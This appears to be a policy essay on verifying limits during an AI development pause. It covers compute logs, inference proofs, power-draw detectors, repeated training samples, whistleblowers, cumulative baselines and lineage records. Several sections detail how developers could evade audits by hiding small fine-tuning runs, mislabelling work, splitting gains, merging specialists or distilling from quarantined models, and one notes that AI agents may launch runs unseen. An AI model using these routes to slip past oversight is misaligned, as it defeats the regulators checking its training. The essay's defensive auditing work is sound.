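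Some newer methods check the answers themselves. *TOPLOC* takes a compact fingerprint of a model's internal activity while it answers. Unlike with a cryptographic hash, small changes in the activity change the fingerprint only slightly, so the method tolerates small rounding differences between chips. In the paper's experiments, it detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the precision of the arithmetic, with no false alarms. A short fine-tuning run may alter the internal activity much less than substituting a different model, so an auditor should test the method on that case before relying on it.

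Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic method in which the provider commits to a particular model, then proves mathematically that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of responses, including those to the developer's own staff. But none of these methods can reveal a second model on computers the auditor doesn't know about.

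### Records of computing use

Every undeclared run needs chips, so the search for one starts with a record of what the developer's chips were doing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any limit on AI development by using computing power that nobody monitors. An auditor therefore has to check the company's account of its monitored computing and rule out any use of other chips.

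*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a possible system in which the company logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours used, along with other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Work | What else the company logs |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
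| Answering customers | Account, model, tokens, transcript, and whether the data feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Account, model, tokens, transcript, and any AI research jobs launched |
| Monitoring of models | Owner, model, tokens, transcript, and the work being monitored |

The company leaves out transcripts where it has agreed not to keep a customer's data. It then converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100 hours, and sorts the jobs using both AI and human judgement. Work counts as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Capability work includes training, generating training data and running experiments. Dean and Larsen admit that the definition is imprecise. The company also estimates how much of its computing was idle, for example because chips were spare, broken or newly delivered.

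The company publishes its computing totals about every two weeks. In an invented example, capability research accounts for 64% of the computing, customers for 19% and idle chips for 7%. The company also describes about 30 projects that it classed as non-capability work, picked at random with probability proportional to the computing they used. An outside auditor checks the disclosure, and the published report lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

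An auditor might begin by counting the chips, multiplying by the hours in the period, and checking that the logged work and idle time add up to that total. They could then open a sample of entries, read the code and data, and follow the links between jobs to see, for instance, whether a supposed safety evaluation produced examples for a training run. Invoices from cloud providers would help show whether the company had rented computers elsewhere. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about outside computing and misclassified capability work, because both can happen without anyone deciding to lie. They want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither.

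Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in the rules for counting compute could create loopholes. For example, a developer could use most of a project's compute to produce and filter excellent training examples, then train on them for an hour. If the rules counted only that hour, the project would appear to have used very little compute.

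Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their scheme "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown". They think additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. That figure is best read as an informed guess, because Larsen and Dean (2026) say in the blog version of the proposal that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

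The details the scheme requires for research jobs include the code and datasets but not the model. These are enough to total the computing used, which is the scheme's purpose, but an auditor of fine-tuning also needs to know which weights went into each job and which came out. Requiring hashes of the starting and finishing checkpoints would fix this and supply the entries for a register of successive versions.

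### How small runs disappear in the totals

An error of 6% is far too large for finding a fine-tuning run, though it may be tolerable for a limit on a company's total capability research. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips, which provide 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If the error is a share of that total, about 2 million chip-hours could go unaccounted for. By MIRI's estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 from scratch would take just over half of that. The medical-coding run needs about 34 chip-hours, so the developer could hide about 59,000 runs of that size.

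The random project descriptions would not help much either, because projects are picked in proportion to their computing. If the developer labelled the run as safety work, and safety work took 4% of the developer's computing, the run would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being among the 30 projects picked. Picking projects this way is sensible for checking totals, but an auditor looking for fine-tuning would do better to give every job that changes a model's weights the same chance of being picked, however short the job.

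A large pretraining run is also hard to conceal because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and needs a large staff and a lot of electricity. The medical-coding run, by contrast, takes sixteen chips for two hours, and those chips together use about as much power as a home electric-car charger. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $100. The weights would fit on a portable drive, so an employee could do the training on rented computers in another country.

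A run that uses little compute can still produce a real gain in capability, but the long reinforcement-learning runs that probably produce the largest gains are easier to detect. A log with an error of a few per cent may reveal a secret run large enough to train a new reasoning model, if the run takes up a large share of the company's chips. The same log will almost certainly miss a secret run on a few thousand examples.

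### Repeating samples of declared training

The auditor can check whether the log entry for a training job is true by repeating part of the job. The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, together with the code, the random seed and the data it used in between. The auditor picks an interval, loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The two should differ if the developer used different data or trained for longer than it recorded. For reinforcement learning, the developer also has to save the model's attempts and their grades, because a repeat would otherwise produce different attempts.

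Rounding can make results differ slightly even when the developer is honest. To compare hashes, both sides need software that performs the arithmetic in exactly the same order. Otherwise the auditor has to accept any result within a small distance of the saved checkpoint, and a developer might be able to hide small changes within that distance.

If a developer falsified 20 of the 100 intervals in a long run, repeating 10 intervals chosen at random would catch at least one falsified interval about 90% of the time. If the developer falsified only one, the chance would be 10%. The auditor can repeat a short declared run in full instead of sampling it. Repeating the whole medical-coding run would cost another $100, although an undeclared run that small would be easy to hide.

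Finding a place to do this is hard because the auditor needs the developer's weights, code and data, and both sides must trust the computers. The developer must be sure that the computers will not leak its secrets, and the auditor must be sure that they run the chosen code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI report, call this "a tall order". They judge that checking for large training runs at known data centres would be difficult overall, and that most of the methods they review need years of research before anyone can use them.

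*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates an agreement to regulate data-centre computing as not verifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme in the report would install special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre where countries could run confidential computations once they had all inspected it. The rating applies to data-centre rules in general, so it only indirectly supports repeating training runs.

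Both reports assume that a government may be trying to cheat. A national audit of private companies would be easier, because the auditor could repeat runs on isolated machines at the developer's site. Scher and Thiergart also think physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Repeating a declared run can't reveal an undeclared one, however trustworthy the computers are. It can only reduce the number of chip-hours that nobody has checked. An auditor trying to rule out a secret pretraining run can stop when too few unchecked chip-hours remain for one. To rule out a secret medical-coding run, the auditor would have to account for all but 34 of the 33.6 million chip-hours in each fortnight, which no sampling scheme could do.

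### Approved models only, or verified training

Governments could instead prevent most chips from training at all. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification from training verification. In inference-only verification, the auditor establishes that the monitored chips do nothing but inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers, and only with permitted models. This rules out fine-tuning on those chips. Training verification permits fine-tuning but is harder to carry out, because the auditor must check that training stays within agreed limits. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later.

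The main argument for that order is speed. An auditor of inference can rerun a recorded prompt on the approved model and check whether the answer matches the record, without judging what the developer was trying to achieve. Physical measures can also make training impractical. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that new weights would be lost before anyone could copy them all, and recomputing outputs to block nearly all hidden communication. It estimates that such measures might take about a year to put in place, and that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms.

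The alternative in the short term may be harsher. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Chips that could serve existing models but not train new ones would be much less disruptive for companies and their customers.

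The argument for training verification is that an inference-only rule would forbid security repairs and other useful adjustments. As flaws accumulated, pressure to end the pause would grow, and governments that had built no tools for verifying training couldn't permit safe training without permitting all training. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only tools, the easier approach, but doesn't regard them as useless or want a rush into training verification.

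Inference-only measures may also work less well against small runs than against large ones. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to limit data flow in and out of a group of, for example, 128 chips. Answers to users would fit through the connection, but the constant updates that a large training run sends between groups would not. A small run could fit within one group. By MIRI's figures, 128 H100s could finish the medical-coding run in about 16 minutes. The resulting weights could also be small enough to send out quickly. At 10 megabytes a second, sending all 400 gigabytes of weights would take 11 hours, but sending LoRA weights a thousandth of that size would take 40 seconds. Frequent memory wipes and recomputed outputs are therefore more important for stopping fine-tuning than limits on data flow.

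Outside sensors might add another check. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current a chip drew while idle, training or doing inference. A detector fitted only to idling and inference flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically after three seconds. This is better than Scher and Thiergart expected from power measurements, although they said temporary access to the operator's code could make such methods feasible.

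The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, so an auditor would have to look for alarms that lasted or that affected several chips at once. If the operator secretly trained a model while the auditor was recording permitted work, the detector could later miss hidden training without any sign that something was wrong. Because the detector treats all training as forbidden, it suits inference-only chips. Where fine-tuning is legal, it could show when training took place but not whether the developer had kept to its declaration.

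For a pause that allows fine-tuning, dividing the chips into two groups seems better than treating them all the same way. Most would run only approved models. A small group, under much closer supervision, would do all the declared training, and the auditor would repeat the runs there. A thousand H100s could do the medical-coding run about 700 times a day, so ordinary repairs would not need a large group. Any sign of training elsewhere would then be suspicious, whatever its purpose. The arrangement still depends on knowing where all the chips are, and it would not cover rented or smuggled ones.

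### People who would know

Staff can reveal what logs and sensors miss, including runs on outside computers and falsely labelled projects. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, partly because they have strong precedents and can be used to check many kinds of claim. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies use their computing power, if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating. It would still prefer auditors with wide access inside the companies.

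Interviews work best when the auditor asks about details it can compare with the records. It could ask engineers separately which versions of the model they used that week and which run produced each one, then look for versions whose hashes the developer never filed. The auditor should choose whom to interview, and the developer shouldn't be able to find out who said what.

People are less likely to expose a small run than a large one. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know about a pretraining run, the chance that at least one reports it is about 98%. If three people know about a fine-tuning run, the chance is about 6%. If an AI agent starts the run, there may be no human witness, which is a good reason for the log to record which agent launched each job.

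Penalties can make the company look for hidden runs itself. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their computing totals in documents where a false statement has legal consequences, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be liable for them. This would help most against managers or employees who hid a run from the leadership. If the leadership ordered the run, the auditor would depend on someone lower in the company to report it, and that person would need protection from dismissal and from any confidentiality agreement the company tried to enforce.

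## Many small runs that each stay under the limit

A developer can also advance frontier capabilities without hiding anything. Suppose it declares ten fine-tuning runs in a row, and each adds 2 percentage points to the model's score on the auditor's 500-question test. Every run stays under the 3-point limit, but if the gains accumulate, the model's score rises from 62% to 82%.

If the audit uses a rolling baseline, the auditor compares each new version with the one produced by the latest approved run, so many small runs can each stay under the limit while their total gain exceeds it. With a fixed baseline, the auditor compares every version with the model as it stood when the pause began. If each run adds about 2 points, the second run would then show a gain of about 4.

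More precise tests don't solve the problem. With 500 questions, an equivalence test would pass a run that gained 2 points only about 12% of the time, but it would also delay most harmless runs. With 20,000 questions, it would almost always pass a run that gained 1 point. That result would be correct because the rules allow a 1-point gain, but ten such runs would add 10 points.

### Three Claude models with equal loss

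Three models that Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025 illustrate how much a series of modest steps can add up to. The figures are Kaplan's, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 7.6 |

Both steps would have stayed under a limit of 8 index points per step, even though the total gain was 10.5. Each release probably came from many training runs, so an auditor who judged those runs one at a time would have seen even smaller gains.

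Similar losses don't prove that the models share one pretrained model, and the same is true of GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The series therefore illustrates steps that would each pass individually, but it doesn't measure how repeated fine-tuning changed a single set of weights.

### Whether the gains add up

Ten runs would add up to 20 points if each run added as much as the one before. The closest published test of this may be NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes eight successive reinforcement-learning runs on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Over the series, the model's average single-attempt score improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

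The first run ended with falling scores on held-out questions, and the second run, with the same settings, improved them. The gains were levelling off by the end of the fifth run. In the sixth and seventh, NVIDIA had the model attempt each problem 32 times instead of 16, and the scores rose again. The eighth run allowed longer answers and brought slight improvements.

NVIDIA kept the series going partly by using a technique that resembles a rolling baseline. The training procedure penalised the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. As the model changed, this penalty came to dominate and the updates shrank, so NVIDIA periodically replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model. Each replacement let the model move further from its starting point.

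The eight runs together took about 16,000 hours on H100 chips. At the chip speed MIRI assumes, that is about 6 × 10^22 operations, or 7 × 10^21 per run on average. A typical run would therefore have been too small to need a declaration under MIRI's draft treaty. The model was tiny compared with frontier models and probably had more room to improve, so the size of its gains is a poor guide to what a large developer could achieve.

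Gains from reinforcement learning on one kind of task do eventually run out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits them with an S-shaped curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computing used so far, R₀ the score before training, A the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid the computing at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. As an illustration, take a starting score of 62%, a ceiling of 82%, a steepness of 2 and a midpoint after five equal runs.

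| Run | Gain from this run (points) | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 16.0 |

No run in this example gains more than about 2.5 points, so all ten stay within the limit, and diminishing returns reduce the total gain only from 20 points to 16. The example assumes that ten short runs have the same effect as one long run. It also shows why a small first gain shouldn't reassure an auditor. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that the curve is flattest near the start and near the ceiling, and that estimates at either end are less reliable.

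The ceiling may also be a long way off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that the plateau usually appears only late, far beyond what most runs with limited computing reach. Before then, a simpler formula fits about as well, in which every doubling of the total computing adds the same number of points. If each doubling added 2 points, a developer that wanted 2 points from every run would have to double the total with every run, and the tenth run would need 512 times as much computing as the first. The later runs would then be fairly easy to spot in records of computing use.

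A developer can avoid some of these diminishing returns by switching to a different kind of task. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of grading them. A company with that many could add a few in each declared run. It might not need new data every time, since *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that when data are scarce, the total amount of training matters more than whether each example is new. An auditor who looked only for new data in each declaration could therefore miss further gains from reused data.

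It is less clear how far such gains spread beyond the trained tasks. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model in late pretraining can learn about 3 bits of information from each token. Reinforcement learning on a task that either succeeds or fails gives at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may be more than 10,000 tokens long. According to the essay, this calculation gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn. Its hypothesis is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skill. If so, ten runs on ten subjects would produce ten separate improvements that each barely raise the score on a general test, while ten runs on cyberattacks could add up to one large and dangerous gain.

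Forgetting can offset some of these gains, because training on a new task can weaken older skills. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a Qwen model whose further pretraining had raised its average score on six groups of abilities from 61.5 to 70.1, while its general reasoning score fell from 77.1 to 75.3. Developers can limit this loss, for example by mixing in old tasks or using an earlier version of the model as an extra teacher. Forgetting therefore makes a total of 20 points less likely, but it is not a reliable safeguard for a pause.

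### Combining separately tuned models

A developer can also do the runs in parallel, training several specialists from the same checkpoint and then combining them. The simplest method is to average their weights, which requires no training. Multi-teacher distillation is more effective. The combined model writes its own answers, the specialist in the relevant subject supplies the probabilities it would have given to each token, and training moves the combined model's probabilities towards the specialist's.

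Large developers already work this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek combined more than ten teacher models into one model for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one expert for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness and safety. The developers could evaluate each expert before combining them.

Liang and colleagues, most of them at the video company Kuaishou, trained six specialist models from one checkpoint. They then combined the six into one model of the same size and measured how much of the specialists' capabilities it kept.

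| Ability | Starting model | Specialist in that ability | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Business tasks with tools | 72.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| Understanding business content | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| Reasoning in a special field | 64.5 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| Average | 70.1 | 73.7 | 73.6 |

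The combined model kept 97% of the specialists' average gain. Merging the weights directly kept only 24% to 42%, depending on the method. Distillation without the team's refinements kept 30% and lowered the score on business tasks with tools from 72.9 to 69.3.

Suppose an auditor had limited the gain in these models' average score to 3 points. If each specialist improved only in its own subject, its average would have risen by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and all six would have passed. The combined model gained 3.5 points over the common starting checkpoint, so it would have failed. But if the developer had named the strongest specialist as the baseline, the measured gain would have been about 2.6 points, and the combined model would have passed.

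The specialists in this study had moved far from their starting checkpoint, which makes them harder to combine. Liang and colleagues note that in earlier research, simple weight merging recovered most of the gains of specialists that stayed close to the checkpoint. Small fine-tuning runs will often produce specialists like these, so a pause that allows only small runs may leave developers with the models that are easiest to merge.

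### Reading ten results together

An auditor with a rolling baseline may still notice a series of small gains. Suppose each audit uses 500 fresh questions, so that chance errors in one test don't affect the next, and the auditor flags any measured gain above 3.7 points, the threshold for statistical significance. The auditor then has about a 23% chance of flagging a run with a true gain of 2 points, and about a 92% chance (1 − 0.77^10) of flagging at least one of ten such runs.

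Even ten runs that don't change the model's capabilities raise at least one flag about 40% of the time. If the limit applies to each run separately, a flag also wouldn't lead to a finding of a violation, because a larger retest would show that the model gained about 2 points in the flagged run, which the rules allow.

Comparing every version with the fixed baseline is much more effective, because the gain grows while the error stays about the same.

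| Run | True gain since the pause began | Chance of a flag, rolling baseline | Chance of a flag, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 points | 23% | 56% |
| 3 | 6 points | 23% | 85% |
| 4 | 8 points | 23% | 97% |

The total passes the test's minimum detectable gain of 6.3 points at the fourth run.

The auditor may not always be able to use the fixed baseline. The original test may have become too easy, for example, or the old model may no longer run on the developer's current systems. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, can then combine the results of successive audits. Factories use such charts to notice when a machine is drifting slowly out of adjustment. The auditor starts with a total of zero and updates it after each run:

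S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − k).

Here x_i is the measured gain from run i, and k is an allowance that the auditor subtracts each time so that chance variation doesn't build up. The usual choice for k is half the gain the auditor wants to detect, or 1 point in this case. The total can't fall below zero, which limits how much a drop in one run can offset gains in later runs. The auditor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h. The table uses h = 8 points and invented results.

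| Run | Measured gain | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 9.4 (alarm) |

None of the six results would have raised a flag on its own. A chart with these settings gives one false alarm in about 160 harmless runs, according to a standard approximation. The next table compares the chart with two other procedures whose thresholds are set to give the same rate of false alarms.

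| Procedure | Average number of runs before it detects a steady gain of 2 points per run |
|---|---|
| Separate tests against a rolling baseline | 18 |
| CUSUM of those tests | 8 |
| Tests against a fixed baseline | 3 |

So the chart is a useful second choice, but its main weakness is the allowance. A developer that gained only half a point per run would, on average, complete about 52 runs before the alarm, gaining 26 points. A smaller allowance would catch slower gains but cause more false alarms, unless the auditor also made each test more precise.

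### A fixed baseline and a total allowance

The most direct remedy is to limit the total gain since the pause began, which the rules could set at 3 points however many runs the developer makes. The auditor should enforce this limit by testing the newest version against the fixed baseline, not by adding up the gains measured in earlier audits. Each measured gain has its own error, so the sum of ten would have a standard error of about 7 points, compared with 2.2 for a single direct comparison.

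A rolling baseline is still worth keeping because, if the total exceeds the allowance, comparing successive versions can help identify which run contributed most. The developer may then have to withdraw only that run.

A fixed baseline becomes harder to use as the pause goes on. The auditor has to retest the old model with any better prompts that people discover, and the old and new versions will have the same results on fewer questions as training continues. If their results became completely unrelated, the minimum detectable gain would rise from 6.3 to about 8.9 points.

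A total allowance also makes later audits harder to pass. Suppose a model has already gained 2 of its 3 allowed points, and the developer then does a run that doesn't change its capabilities. An equivalence test with 2,000 questions would pass the new version only about 23% of the time, while one with 20,000 questions would pass it about 88% of the time. The auditor would therefore need to save its largest tests for models that have used most of their allowance.

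Developers would probably use the allowance early on the products that earn the most. If a serious security flaw appeared later, the remaining allowance might be too small for the repair. The rules could reserve part of the allowance, say 1 of the 3 points, for repairs that the auditor has confirmed are necessary.

### Branches, merged models and affiliated companies

To apply a total limit, the auditor has to know which baseline each model descends from. A lineage record lists the checkpoint each version came from. For example, a developer might train two versions from the same baseline, one in mathematics and one in software, and then merge them.

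| Version | Comes from | Gain over its strongest parent | Gain over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Model at the start of the pause | | 0 points |
| B | A | 2 points | 2 points |
| C | A | 2 points | 2 points |
| D | B and C | 1.8 points | 3.8 points |

Version D passes a 3-point limit against either parent but fails against the fixed baseline. The record should list every parent of a merged model, and the auditor should test the merged model even if the developer made it without training. It makes more sense to require an audit of any combination the developer wants to use than to test all possible mergers in advance, which would be impractical because six branches allow 57 combinations of two or more.

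The record should also list any models whose answers were used for training, because a model can learn from another model's answers without copying any of its weights. A developer that kept a quarantined model after it failed its audit could use that model's answers to train an approved one in several small steps. Each step might pass on its own, but the record would show that they all used answers from the quarantined model.

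The entries in a lineage record can be wrong, and hashes don't show which checkpoint a file came from. The auditor would therefore have to check some of the links by repeating part of the training, which takes a lot of compute when there are many branches.

Separate companies could also exceed the limit together. If one company improved a model by 3 points and sold the weights to a second, the second could declare them as its own starting point and add another 3. The buyer should therefore have to keep the model's original baseline. Companies under common ownership should share one allowance, and so should partners that exchange weights or training data made by their models. Regulators would still have to decide how close a partnership must be to count. A published model would be difficult to cover, because anyone can download it and train it further.

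The rules could also limit the number of runs. Four runs of up to 3 points each could add at most 12 points, if every audit were correct. This limit is easy to understand and needs no long-term comparison, but it counts a two-hour repair the same as a month of reinforcement learning. Developers would then combine several changes in one run, making it harder to tell which change had raised the score. They could also dispute what counts as a run. NVIDIA stopped, adjusted and restarted its training many times, which could be counted as one run or eight.

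### Anthropic's six-month trigger

Anthropic once had a rule that counted small changes together. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. A model met this definition if it improved on automated tests by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in effective computing, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements.

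Dividing the work into smaller runs would not have delayed the second trigger. Anthropic measured the accumulated changes in calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate their effect. It also compared new models with the last fully assessed model, not the latest version, so a series of small updates could not keep restarting the count.

Six months can be a long time, though, since at Epoch's estimated rate of progress the frontier rises by about 7 index points in that period. Anthropic's policy partly addressed this by requiring each full assessment to include an informal forecast of whether more training and better elicitation would change the results before the next one. If a model was only just below a dangerous threshold, a senior official could restrict further training. A pause could similarly require more frequent audits as a developer approached its total allowance.

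The 2024 rule was weaker than the one it replaced. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to test every three months for the effects of fine-tuning and better tools. *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the new policy required only "routine" checks of whether six months had passed, and argued for a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

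Anthropic dropped the trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic still listed that version as current in early December.

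Between its regular reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. A series of small updates might never trigger this requirement, because the company could analyse each version and then compare the next one with it. The regular reports limit this problem because they come out on a schedule, however much any single model has improved. But they are meant to judge whether the risks are acceptable, and neither version of the policy limited how much a model could improve. Both versions are therefore precedents for when to review accumulated changes, but not for how to respond to them.

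### Deliberate splitting and ordinary development

Most developers that make ten small runs are repeating an ordinary cycle of training a model, looking for problems and adjusting the data, with no intent to evade the limit. NVIDIA, for example, divided its work into eight runs because scores fell, answers became repetitive or progress stalled. The records of such work could look much like those of a developer that had planned a 20-point improvement and split it into ten runs to stay under the limit.

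An auditor could look for signs of deliberate splitting, such as training runs that repeatedly stop just before the expected gain reaches the limit, or internal plans for a large improvement that the developer then declared in parts. But proof would often depend on emails and interviews, and if an AI agent managed the training, there might be no person who decided to split anything.

The same problem arises in banking. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit is an offence only if the customer did it to avoid the report. Under a pause, whether a developer may use a model doesn't need to depend on intent, because a model that is 20 points stronger has the same effect on the frontier whether its developer planned the gain or arrived at it through honest maintenance. If the limit applies to the total gain, the auditor only has to show how far the newest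 version is from the fixed baseline.

Intent would still matter for penalties. A developer that exceeded the total by accident might only have to go back to an earlier version, while one that split its runs on purpose could also face a fine or lose its right to make further runs. Deciding penalties separately would let the auditor lock up a model quickly without first accusing anyone of cheating.

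### Gains without a training run

A developer can also improve a system without changing the model's weights, for example by writing better prompts or giving the model better software tools. The 2024 policy counted such improvements together with fine-tuning. A before-and-after audit tends to leave them out, because the auditor deliberately gives both versions the same tools.

To separate the two kinds of gain, the auditor could test three combinations.

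| Weights | Prompts and tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | As at the start of the pause | 62% |
| Fixed baseline | Current | 67% |
| Newest version | Current | 69% |

In this invented case, training contributed 2 points and better tools contributed 5, so the system improved by 7. The new weights would pass a 3-point limit on training, and they should, since blocking them would leave most of the improvement in place. The order of the tests can affect how much of the improvement is attributed to training and how much to tools, because fine-tuning may teach a model to use a tool that the older version handles badly.

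Whether the 5 points should count depends on what governments want to pause. A limit on the whole system would be closer to the aim of holding back frontier capabilities, but it would be much harder to enforce because a developer can't stop customers and independent programmers from writing better prompts and tools. The rules could more reasonably cover the tools a developer builds for its own AI research, where it controls both the model and the software around it.
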